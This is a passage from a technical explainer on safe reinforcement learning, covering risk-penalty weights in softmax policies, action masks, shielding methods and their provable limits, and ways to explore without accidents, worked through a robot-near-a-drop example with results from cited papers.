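| Direct route | 10 | 5% | Weight above 41 |
| A shorter detour | 9 | 1% | Weight above 111 |
| A longer, perfectly safe route | 7 | 0% | Weight below 1,000 |
| Waiting | 6 | 0% | Weight below 2,000 |

It helps to state the risks as counts, such as one fall in 1,000 trips, and to say what a fall involves.

People's answers are rarely consistent enough for exact bounds, so with many pairs the designer can fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers. The probability that a judge prefers action a to action b is

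1 / (1 + exp(−[β_Q·ΔQ − β_I·ΔI − β_R·ΔR − β_D·ΔD]))

where each Δ is the value for a minus the value for b. Dividing each of the other coefficients by β_Q gives the weights. If β_Q is 0.5, β_I is 20 and β_R is 60, then λ₁ is 40 and λ₂ is 120.

The formula is a softmax over two actions with temperature 1/β_Q, which measures how inconsistent the judges were. The robot doesn't need to be equally inconsistent, so a designer can use the fitted weights with a much lower temperature.

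Like the budget data, the pairs need to separate the measures, for example by comparing a harmless hole with a short power cut. The disagreement weight is the hardest to fit because few people have a view on how heavily to penalise a standard deviation, so it is easier to choose a safety margin. To penalise the mean predicted risk plus one standard deviation, the designer sets λ₃ equal to λ₂.

### Signs that a weight is wrong

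The clearest sign that a penalty weight is too low is a measured cost that stays over the budget while the return is high. The weight is also too low if doubling an action's predicted risk barely changes its probability, because the penalty is then too small compared with the gaps in task value or with the temperature. An automatically tuned weight is too low if it is still rising when training ends or has reached its upper bound.

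The upper bound itself can cause this. Kwon and colleagues chose theirs by testing eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and taking the largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. The bounds ranged from 1 to 30, depending on the task. The automatic weight peaked at 25% to 46% of the bound on average, so the bound left room for it to rise further in those tests.

However, the rule is based only on return. For the robot, it would set the bound at 1,000, where the average task value is still 77% of 9.70, but meeting the budget of 0.0005 requires a weight of 2,000. The bound also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If the scale were shifted so that waiting counted as 0 instead of 6, the robot would behave identically at every weight, but the bound would drop to 30, at which the robot falls about 30 times in 1,000 decisions.

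A weight that is too high leaves the cost far below the budget and the return low, as with the fixed weight for Ant. The agent may stand still, circle in a safe area or keep waiting. It may also give up a lot of task value over differences in predicted risk that are smaller than the critic's errors. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make training unstable when a neural network has to learn the values.

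OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, notes that an automatically adjusted penalty weight tends to give low reward if its starting value or step size is too large, and constraint violations if either is too small.

If the cost is over budget and the return is also low, changing the weight may not help. The agent may not have learned any behaviour that is both safe and useful, or the risk critic may be ranking actions wrongly. The designer can test the critic by raising the weight sharply while keeping the values and the critic fixed. The average predicted risk at each decision has to fall or stay the same, so if the measured cost doesn't fall with it, either the predictions are wrong or the harm arises in states where every action is equally dangerous.

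## Blocking actions outright: masks and shields

A penalty lowers an action's score, but a high enough task value can always outweigh it. This matters most when the task values are wrong. In the earlier example, the robot at the drop could also jump off the edge. Jumping had a value of 0, and the softmax picked it about once in 25,000 decisions at temperature 1. A penalty of 20 would cut that to about once in 12 trillion. But if an error in the learned values raised the value of jumping to 30, its score after the penalty would be 10, the same as the direct route's, and the robot would jump on 46% of decisions.

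If the designer blocks the jump, its probability stays at zero whatever value the agent assigns to it. Blocking makes sense when no task could justify the action, when the rules forbid it, or when the harm budget is zero. But the robot then can't take the action even in an emergency that calls for it. Blocking also protects only against actions that a person or program has correctly identified as unsafe.

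### What a mask does

A mask gives each blocked action a score of minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the action drops out of the softmax sum, and the remaining probabilities scale up proportionally to sum to one. Masking the robot's direct route therefore has the same effect as sampling again whenever the policy picks that route. With the mask, the robot falls 0.88 times in 1,000 decisions and has an average task value of 7.76. A penalty weight of 158 on fall risk gives 1.0 falls and a value of 7.73, so the mask does slightly better on both measures here.

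The masked policy also has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original among all policies that never take a blocked action.

Software often uses a large negative number, such as minus 100 million, in place of minus infinity. This works unless the mask blocks every action. In that case all the scores are equal, so the softmax picks uniformly among the blocked actions, including the worst. With a true minus infinity, the program would instead divide zero by zero and fail visibly. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent should do when every action is blocked.

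### How a mask changes learning

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected and lower the probability of those that turn out worse. To do this, they calculate how the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with each logit z. For a masked softmax at temperature 1, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to z_b is

- 1 − π(b) if b is the chosen action a,
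- −π(b) if b is another allowed action,
- 0 if b is blocked.

A common mistake is to draw the action from the masked policy but calculate this derivative from the original probabilities. Suppose the direct route is blocked and the robot takes the detour:

| Logit | Derivative, masked probabilities | Derivative, original probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0 | −0.867 |
| Detour | 0.119 | 0.883 |
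| Wait | −0.119 | −0.016 |

The wrong version changes the direct route's logit even though the robot learned nothing about that route. The logit falls if the detour goes well and rises if it goes badly.

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) show that masking invalid actions still yields a valid policy gradient. They also compare masks with penalties in a simplified real-time strategy game, where most of the commands an agent can form are invalid. Agents with a mask learned to gather resources on maps of every size tested. Agents that were instead penalised for each invalid command could learn on the smallest map, but penalties didn't scale to larger ones.

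This is good evidence that masks speed up learning when most actions are useless. It is weaker evidence about safety, since an invalid command in the game harms nobody. The experiment also put the penalty in the reward, so each agent had to try invalid commands before it could learn to avoid them. It didn't test a penalty on the action score, which works from the first decision if the designer already knows which actions are bad.

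Because the derivative is zero, the agent also doesn't learn to avoid blocked actions. The direct route's logit may still be high after a million masked decisions, so removing the mask can bring the danger back immediately. In a neural network, the logit may also have drifted, because training on the allowed actions changes parameters that all the logits share.

### How to compute a shield

A person can write a mask by hand when the forbidden actions are obvious. Otherwise, a program has to work out which actions lead to trouble later. A shield is a component that does this, usually from a model of the environment, and replaces any action it doesn't allow. Pranger and Königh­ofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

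1. Build a model of the environment that keeps only the features relevant to safety.
2. State a safety property, such as "the robot doesn't fall within h steps".
3. For each state and action, compute the probability of violating the property if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.
4. Allow the actions for which this probability is at most a threshold δ.

The third step works backwards from the unsafe states. Let m_k(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failing within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. In a safe state, m_0(s) = 0 and

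m_k(s) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)·m_{k−1}(s′)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The risk of action a is then Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)·m_{h−1}(s′).

Suppose a robot can step onto a ledge and then needs three more steps to cross it, each with a 5% chance of a fall whatever it does. From the last position on the ledge, the lowest achievable risk is 5%. From the one before, it is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and from the first it is 14.3%. The risk of stepping onto the ledge therefore depends on the horizon h:

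| Steps ahead | Risk of stepping onto the ledge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 9.75% |
| 4 or more | 14.3% |

With a threshold of 10%, the shield blocks the ledge only if it looks at least four steps ahead.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect in an environment where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can send the agent into an unsafe state at any step. Their shield had a risk threshold of 5%. With a 100-step lookahead, the trained agents always took the safe road, but with a six-step lookahead they failed in 40.1% of runs, the same as agents without a shield. If the risk is the same at every step, a 40.1% failure rate over 100 steps means about 0.5% per step. Over six steps that is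 only about 3%, which is within the threshold.

Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, computes all the risks once before training and stores them. Changing the threshold only requires comparing the stored risks with the new value. Their example uses a 15-step horizon and a 5% threshold.

The hard part is building the model, which means writing it in a specialised language, deciding which features to leave out, and supplying a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states. If the designer doesn't know how likely other agents are to behave in different ways, they can treat those agents as opponents who always do the most dangerous thing. The guarantee then holds however those agents behave, but the shield may block many actions. In every case the guarantee applies only to the model, so the shield doesn't protect against hazards the model leaves out.

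A shield's risk is usually lower than the output of the risk critics described earlier, because it is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible after the present action. A critic can predict failures under the agent's actual behaviour, including its mistakes.

### Shields before and after the choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, which for a softmax policy amounts to a mask. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, then replaces the action if it isn't allowed. The post-shield is easier to add to an existing agent because it doesn't need access to the action scores, but the designer has to decide how to replace disallowed actions.

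That rule can matter more than the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, every version blocks the robot's direct route, which it would otherwise choose 86.7% of the time:

| Type of shield | Detour | Wait | Falls per 1,000 decisions | Average task value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.88 | 7.76 |
| Post-shield, replaces with the safest action | 11.7% | 88.3% | 0.12 | 6.23 |
| Post-shield, replaces with the most valuable allowed action | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.98 | 7.97 |

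A fixed replacement, such as braking, is simpler still, but it has to be safe in every state where the shield might use it. Braking may not be safe in fast traffic.

When no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk. Brorholt and colleagues instead allow any action whose risk is within a small margin κ of the safest action's, which leaves the agent some choice when several actions are almost equally risky. For example, if the safest action has a 12% risk and κ is 1 percentage point, the agent can choose among actions with risks of up to 13%.

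Both rules let the agent keep acting even when the shield can no longer provide the safety level the designer specified. In a simulated task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, Brorholt and colleagues' shield used its fallback rule most of the time, and the trained policies failed in 8.3% of runs despite the 5% threshold. Designers should therefore record how often the fallback rule applies. Frequent use means that the agent is reaching dangerous states the shield should have kept it out of, or that the threshold is stricter than the environment permits.

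### Why judging one step at a time fails

Shields with a threshold have a deeper fault, which exists even when the model is perfect. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a small problem, adapted here to the robot. The robot meets three hazards in a row, each with a 10% chance of causing a fall. The first two are optional shortcuts, but the robot can't avoid the third. The designer wants the total probability of a fall to be at most 20%.

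| Shortcuts taken | Total probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

At the first shortcut, a threshold shield calculates the risk as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. This is under the 20% limit, so the shield allows the shortcut. The same calculation at the second shortcut also gives 19%, so the shield allows that one too. The robot can therefore take both and exceed the limit.

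Another common design, the δ-shield, compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. If it allows any action with at most twice the lowest achievable risk, it also permits both shortcuts, because 19% is less than twice 10%. Heck and colleagues prove that δ-shields can fail to provide even a weak form of the safety guarantee.

Repeated decisions make the problem worse. A shield with a 5% threshold allows the robot's direct route on every trip, because waiting afterwards would add no risk. After 20 trips by that route, the chance of at least one fall is 64%.

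In the example with three hazards, a shield with memory solves the problem by allowing the second shortcut only if the robot skipped the first. The shield needs memory because the robot's position at the second shortcut is the same whether or not it took the first.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Designers want a shield to keep the total failure probability within the limit whatever policy the agent follows, and to leave unchanged any policy that already meets the limit. If the limit is zero, a classical shield does both by blocking every action that makes eventual failure possible and allowing all others.

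Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield has both properties, even with perfect memory and unlimited computing power. The counterexample has five states and can be pictured as a lift that takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability. On each floor, the robot can take the stairs safely or jump, which always ends in a fall. The limit on the probability of a fall is 50%.

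| Policy | Probability of a fall | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs on both floors | 0% | Yes |
| Jump on floor 1, stairs on floor 2 | 50% | Yes |
| Stairs on floor 1, jump on floor 2 | 50% | Yes |
| Jump on both floors | 100% | No |

Suppose the robot arrives on floor 1 and tries to jump. If the shield blocks the jump, it interferes with the second policy in the table, which is within the limit. If the shield allows the jump, it has to block jumping on floor 2 to rule out the last policy, and that interferes with the third policy.

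A failure probability depends on everything that might have happened, but the shield observes only the events that occurred. When the robot is on floor 1, the shield can't determine what it would have done on floor 2, and more memory doesn't help because the robot hasn't been to floor 2.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

No shield can have both properties, so Heck and colleagues construct shields that give up part of one. These shields work directly on softmax policies because they check the whole set of action probabilities at each step. If the probabilities are acceptable, the shield leaves them unchanged. Otherwise, it masks every action except the safest.

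The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere it didn't go. It adds up the extra risk at each step:

incurred risk = Σ_k (probability of reaching step k by this path) × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it)

and allows a choice as long as the sum stays within the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. With the three hazards, this allowance is 20% − 10% = 10%. The first shortcut uses 19% − 10% = 9%. The robot survives it with probability 0.9, so the second would use another 0.9 × 9% = 8.1%, and the shield blocks it.

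The optimistic shield fails in the lift example. Jumping on floor 1 uses 0.5 × 100% = 50%, which is exactly the allowance, so the shield permits it. The calculation is the same on floor 2, so the robot can jump on both floors and is certain to fall.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It adds up how much safety the agent has gained over the worst possible policy, and allows a risky choice only once this gain reaches the worst possible risk minus the limit. With the three hazards, the required gain is 27.1% − 20% = 7.1%. The gain starts at zero, so the shield blocks the first shortcut. Skipping it raises the gain to 27.1% − 19% = 8.1%, so the shield allows the second. But in the lift example, it allows only the stairs on each floor, because it assumes that the robot would have jumped on the other floor.

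The pessimistic shield always keeps the total within the limit but interferes with many harmless policies. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it may let the total exceed the limit.

A saturated shield lies between the two. It keeps to the limit, but allowing any further policy would break that limit. In the lift example, one saturated shield lets the robot jump with a probability of up to 30% on floor 1 and up to 70% on floor 2. The worst total is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%. Any other split that adds up to 100% works equally well, so somebody has to decide how to divide the allowed risk between the floors.

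Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to decide which actions the shield should allow. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's choices. They allow each choice if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the risk limit. The order matters because a useless choice allowed early can use up risk allowance that a more useful one needs later.

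The same method works while the agent is running, but the shield may change only between runs. If it changed at every step, it could come to allow a robot to jump at floor 1 after the robot arrived there, or at floor 2 in another run that began with the same shield. Each shield would be safe on its own, but the robot would jump at whichever floor the lift took it to.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries. These are the failure probabilities and the shares of proposed choices that the shields allowed, for agents trained without regard to safety and a limit of 20%:

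| Task | Failure without a shield | Classical shield | Threshold on added risk | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, allows 2.0% | 12.5%, allows 73.5% | 12.5%, allows 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, allows 77.1% | 47.9%, allows 100% | 9.7%, allows 90.8% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%, allows 20.7% | 24.0%, allows 100% | 20.0%, allows 65.6% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%, allows 16.0% | 13.9%, allows 91.5% | 20.0%, allows 74.3% |

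In two of the four tasks, the threshold shield allowed every action and exceeded the limit. In the large drone task it was safe and more permissive than the shield built from logs, but its design did not guarantee this.

Shields built from logs work less well when the agent is unpredictable. When the agent in the small drone task chose uniformly at random, the log-based shield allowed 72.2% of choices, no more than the classical one. Random behaviour rarely repeats the same history, so permissions from old runs seldom applied to new ones. A version that ignored the history allowed 81.2%, but in other tasks ignoring the history made the shield much more restrictive. A log-based shield is likely to have the same problem with a softmax policy at a high temperature.

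These methods need only modest computing power, but they all require a complete and correct model. In the largest task, with about 87,000 states, the version that updates between runs still handled about 900 decisions per second.

### Probabilistic logic shields

A probabilistic logic shield doesn't block uncertain actions. It multiplies each action's probability by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales:

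π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s)·P(safe|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s)·P(safe|s,b)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which Yang and others introduced in 2023. It uses a short logic program to calculate the probability that an action is safe. A rule might classify an action as unsafe if it leads to an occupied square, with sensors supplying the probability that the square is occupied. The method needs no model of how the environment changes. Because every step is differentiable, the agent can also learn through the shield with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

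The formula provides less protection than its name suggests. In the robot example, the three actions have a 95%, 99.9% and 100% chance of being safe, so the formula lowers the probability of the direct route only from 86.7% to 86.1%. Falls drop from 43.5 to 43.2 per 1,000 decisions.

Multiplying a softmax probability by P(safe) is the same as subtracting −τ·log P(safe) from the action's score. For the direct route at temperature 1, this is a penalty of −log(0.95) = 0.051. Weighting the 5% fall risk by 100 instead gives a penalty of 5, almost 100 times as large. Multiplying by P(safe) includes no penalty weight, so it can't reflect how serious a fall would be. A 5% chance of scratching the floor and a 5% chance of injuring someone change the probabilities equally.

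If a robot made many decisions and an observer kept only those that ended safely, π⁺ would be each action's share of the decisions kept. The formula is a sensible way to update a belief, but it doesn't make the robot avoid risk.

The method works well when P(safe) is close to 0 or 1, for example when a reliable sensor shows that the next square is occupied. At P(safe) = 0, it becomes a mask. For risks in between, a designer could raise P(safe) to a power k, which multiplies the penalty by k. A k of about 97 would match the penalty of 5.

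### Shielding whole behaviours

The logic program usually evaluates only the next step, so it can miss dangers further ahead. Ascari and colleagues address this by shielding options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". They define an option's safety by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps is safe, then averaging that product over all the ways the option might unfold. For example, an option with twenty steps that are each 98% safe is 67% safe overall.

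Their method learns this number from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate for the current state towards

P(safe|s,a) × [β + (1 − β)·(estimated safety from the next state)]

where β is the probability that the option ends at the next state. The estimate doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among options, so the agent can learn it from data that another policy collected. The shield then multiplies each option's probability by its estimated safety.

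Ascari and colleagues tested option shielding in a simulated city. On the smaller map, the vehicle repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 instead of following the new command, so braking close to a pedestrian could fail. Option shielding had 98% fewer violations there than step-by-step logic shielding if it learned the safety estimates beforehand, and 75% fewer if it learned them during training. On the larger map, pedestrians sometimes blocked the shortest route, and the safe route was a long detour. Option shielding that learned the estimates during training had 87% fewer violations there than the same options without a shield.

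A pretrained estimate requires earlier experience, so the results for estimates learned during training are a better guide for a robot without a simulator. The comparison with step-by-step shielding mixes the effect of the shielding method with the effect of options, which make a distant goal easier to find. On the larger map, the step-by-step agent had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The tests used hand-written options, correct safety rules and noise-free sensors.

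Shielding whole options accounts for how small risks add up, but the formula still penalises risk too weakly. An option that is 67% safe loses only a third of its odds.

### Shields built from uncertain models

Most shields assume that the designer knows the probability of every transition. If the probabilities come from data instead, the shield can treat an estimate as exact or use an interval that probably contains the true value. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30%, where the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and allows it. (This optimism concerns the model. In Heck and colleagues' shields, it concerns the agent's behaviour.)

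*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) samples each action in each state to estimate intervals for the outcome probabilities, then builds a robust shield from those intervals. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the total failure probability stays within the limit during both training and use. The designer sets the chance of this condition holding in advance.

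They also prove that the shield can accommodate every policy that is safe in the worst case, provided that it uses the exact lowest achievable risks and its simplified states preserve relevant differences. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the agent here gives the shield more information. At each step, the agent assigns a failure budget to every state it might reach next, and the worst-case average of these budgets can't exceed its present budget. Before entering the lift, the robot would have to assign, say, 100% to floor 1 and 0% to floor 2. The shield then doesn't need information about what the robot would have done on the other floor.

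In experiments on media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pacman, the robust shield met the required safety level, while a shield built as if the estimates were exact often failed to with small or moderate samples. With too little data, no robust shield could meet that level. With more data, up to 20,000 samples per action and state, the rewards approached those of a shield with a perfect model. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes for each configuration and three random seeds. A policy that fails 10% of the time would complete 15 episodes without a failure about 21% of the time, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

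Sampling includes the dangerous actions, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do it in a simulator. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a fixed set of past data and don't let the agent act until training is over. They combine a shield with a method that copies an existing policy where data are scarce. They report better average and worst-case performance than without the shield, especially with little data. Their shield judges each state separately and ignores past risk, so it doesn't limit the total failure probability the way the robust shield does.

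The type of interval can determine whether a shield allows a useful action. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(log(2/e)/(2n)) around an estimate from n samples, where e is the permitted chance of error. Suppose the robot has crossed the detour 10,000 times and fallen ten times, and e is 0.001. The margin is about 2 percentage points, which puts the upper end of the interval at 2.1%. A shield with a threshold of 1% therefore blocks the detour. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is much narrower for rare events. Its upper end is about 0.25%, so the same shield allows the detour.

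Neither interval can rule out an event entirely. After 10,000 crossings without a fall, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of a fall is still 0.076%. All three groups therefore assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, although Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can instead assume a known minimum probability for every possible transition.

Brorholt and colleagues have neither a simulator nor old data, so their agent builds the model while it learns. A program recomputes the shield every 1,000 runs. At first every action looks dangerous and the shield relies on its fallback rule. They found that a robust shield can then trap the agent, because it blocks unfamiliar actions for the same reason it blocks dangerous ones. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. Over 100 steps, the agent has a 99.4% chance of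 taking at least one unshielded exploratory step, so the method reduces accidents during training but doesn't rule them out.

Across five simulated environments with up to 2,000 states, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield with the true model in most cases. In one environment, where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, trained policies crashed in 99.2% of runs without a shield and 3.9% with the adaptive shield. More frequent updates weren't always better, because each update changes which actions are available and the agent has to adapt. When the agent had to avoid a predator, updating the shield every 250 runs instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the failure rate from 4.5% to 9.7%.

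Robust shields didn't always produce safer policies either. In the aircraft task, the agent first found a mediocre route and then gathered a lot of data about it. This narrowed the intervals along that route, so its worst case looked better than that of safer routes the agent had hardly tried. The robust shield kept the agent on the mediocre route, while optimistic shields let it find a better one.

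### Which action to learn from after an intervention

When a post-shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can learn from either the action the agent proposed or the one it carried out. For example, the robot might propose the direct route and the shield might make it take the detour.

Q-learning can safely learn from the action the robot carried out, regardless of what chose it, because the reward and next state are real information about the detour. Brorholt and colleagues train their agent this way. But when the update looks ahead to the best next action, it should consider only allowed actions. Otherwise, a blocked but high-reward jump can keep drawing the robot into a tunnel, as in the earlier example.

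If the algorithm credits the proposed action instead, the robot learns that "direct route" has a value of 8, because proposing it leads to the detour. That value is accurate while the shield is present, but it gives the robot no reason to stop proposing the direct route. With values of 8, 8 and 6 at temperature 1, the robot proposes the direct route 47% of the time. If somebody removes the shield, the robot falls on 2.4% of decisions. Subtracting 1 from the reward each time the shield intervenes lowers these figures to 24% and 1.3%.

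Policy-gradient methods need more care because they assume the action came from the policy's own probabilities. The original policy takes the detour 11.7% of the time, and a post-shield that replaces the direct route with the detour raises this to 98.4%. An update that pairs an executed detour with the original probability of 11.7% is therefore wrong. The algorithm can either use the proposed action and treat the shield as part of the environment, or use the executed action with the probabilities the shield produced. Masks and probabilistic logic shields make the second option easy because those probabilities have a simple formula.

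With continuous actions, a shield often replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which is called projection. If the speed limit is 1, proposals of 1.2, 1.5 and 3 all become 1. Slightly changing any of these proposals doesn't change the resulting action, so an algorithm that differentiates through the projection gets no gradient towards lower speeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It compares treating the projection as part of the environment with building it into the policy and differentiating through it. Aliasing harmed the second approach more, but with remedies such as a penalty for unsafe proposals, the second approach could match or beat the first.

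A penalty based on the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the missing signal, since a proposal of 3 then receives a larger penalty than one of 1.2. It also trains the agent to stay within the limit by itself, so the shield intervenes less often.

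## Learning without accidents while the estimates are poor

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out which actions are dangerous partly by taking them. Its risk estimates are therefore worst at the start of training, when it also explores most.

Suppose the robot at the drop starts with a risk critic that predicts 0 for every action. Even a penalty weight of 158 then subtracts nothing, so the robot takes the direct route 86.7% of the time. If the critic has a learning rate of 0.01 and somebody puts the robot back after each fall, its risk estimate for the direct route takes about 160 crossings to reach 4%, and about eight of them end in a fall.

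Starting every estimate at 1 doesn't help, because equal penalties cancel in the softmax. If the designer also tells the robot that waiting is safe, waiting scores 6 and the two routes score −148 and −150. The robot then waits forever, so it never learns that the detour is fairly safe.

### What the designer has to supply

Without prior knowledge, an agent can reduce accidents during training but can't rule them out. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2025) uses no knowledge of the environment's physics. Its regulator network multiplies each part of the agent's action by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the predicted cost rises. The paper reports up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated robots. However, the critic that predicts cost still has to learn from violations, and the method works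 only where weaker actions are safer. It suits a running robot with a speed limit, but not a drone, which falls if it cuts its motors.

Other methods avoid more accidents because the designer supplies something in advance:

| Method | What it needs before training |
|---|---|
| Vary an existing policy slightly | A controller that already does the task without accidents |
| Stay where return is possible | A set of plausible models of the environment |
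| Train a risk critic or safety policy first | A simulator, or data that include failures |
| Ask a person | Somebody who can judge the situation and reset the system |

### Small changes to a safe policy

If a clumsy but safe controller exists, the agent can start from it and try small variations. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, first have the agent copy such a controller by storing states and the actions the controller took in them. A new state counts as known if it is close enough to a stored one. In known states, the agent repeats the stored action with a little random noise. In unknown states, the original controller takes over until the agent reaches a known state again. The agent learns only from runs that score within 5% of the best so far, so a bad run can't make the policy worse.

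The amount of noise determines how much risk the agent takes. In a simulated parking task, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0009 caused no crashes, but the car parked little better than the original controller. At 0.09, the car found a shorter path on the other side of an obstacle and earned the most reward, but it crashed in about 79 of 500 trials. At 0.9, it crashed far more often and earned less.

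A simulated helicopter gave a similar result. It never crashed with noise of 0.0009. Raising the noise tenfold cut its losses by more than half but caused some crashes.

A controller is also safe only in conditions like those it was tested in. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbances to the car's steering, the car kept hitting the wall even without exploration noise.

A softmax policy can do something similar by using the safe policy as its reference policy π₀. Suppose the existing policy takes the detour 98% of the time and each of the other two actions 1% of the time. If the new policy multiplies these probabilities by exp(Q/τ), without any risk penalty, the results are:

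| Policy | Direct route | Falls per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| New policy, temperature 10 | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| New policy, temperature 1 | 7.0% | 4.4 |

A high temperature is the cautious setting here because it keeps the new policy close to the old one. Gradually lowering the temperature has the same effect as increasing the noise in the parking task.

### Staying where return is possible

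Moldovan and Abbeel's method works without a controller that can already do the task. It considers only policies that leave the agent able to return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, and picks the one that explores most. The agent calculates this probability over all its plausible models together, which avoids the mistake in the earlier example with two maps.

They prove that finding the best policy under this condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their practical algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, so it may miss some safe policies. It explored simulated Martian terrain better than classical methods did.

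The chosen probability has to be very high if the agent makes many trips, because the chances of getting stuck add up. The condition also doesn't cover harm on the way, so a penalised softmax that uses it still needs a danger term.

### Training for safety in advance

The agent can also learn about danger in a simulator and then use a trained risk critic to screen its actions as it explores. Conservative safety critics are trained to overestimate risk. As McCarthy and colleagues describe the method, the agent draws another action whenever the overestimate exceeds the safety threshold. For a softmax policy, this works like a mask on the actions above the threshold. In the original tests, catastrophic failures during training were significantly rarer than with earlier methods. But with a threshold of 1%, a critic that estimated the detour's risk at 2% instead of 0.1% would block the robot's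 best action.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train a safety policy instead. This policy learns to bring the system back to a stable state, using a simulator that can start the system in any state. Its critics predict how many steps recovery will take and how close the system will come to failure on the way. A second policy then learns to reach various goals. If the predicted recovery time is too long, judged by the worst 10% of predictions, the safety policy takes over until the danger has passed.

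The second prediction corrects a weakness in the first. Recovery time jumps from a finite number to infinity when recovery becomes impossible, but a neural network's output changes smoothly, so the network tends to predict a finite recovery time even for a system that can no longer recover.

The method was tested in simulation on a cart balancing a pole and on a drone. In both systems, doing nothing leads to failure, so the agent has to act. Over 500,000 steps with the cart, the worst of 12 runs had 27 failures. Over a million steps with the drone, the worst of nine runs had seven failures. Some runs had none. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent trained without the safety policy, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track. The drone did almost as well as one trained without the safety policy.

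The settings for switching between policies didn't carry over from one system to the other. For the cart, the best compromise was to switch to the safety policy when recovery was predicted to take more than 70 steps and to switch back when it was predicted to take fewer than 30. Using 30 for both thresholds eliminated failures but left many goals out of reach. For the drone, a single threshold was safer than two.

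At the best compromise setting, all the cart's failures happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch came too late. The number of failures depended heavily on the earlier training. One safety policy had none in three runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. Before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using this disagreement to switch sooner. Both phases used the same simulated systems, so the experiment doesn't test how well a safety policy would transfer from a simulator to a real machine.

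### Asking a person to intervene

In *When to Ask for Help*, the agent calls a person when a classifier estimates that the agent's current state has a less than 50% chance of being reversible. The person resets the system and labels the states visited since the previous reset as reversible or irreversible.

The person only needs to label enough states to find where a run first enters an irreversible state, because all later states are irreversible too. They label the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a run of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels.

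| Simulated task | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug on a table | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running without flipping over | about 750 | 8,748 |

In the first two tasks, the agent needed about one reset for every 25,000 steps, and it asked less often as training progressed.

The agent also learns to avoid the states that the person labels irreversible, because each step in such a state gives a reward slightly below the lowest reward in the task. With a lowest reward of 0, a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to one of these states has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100.

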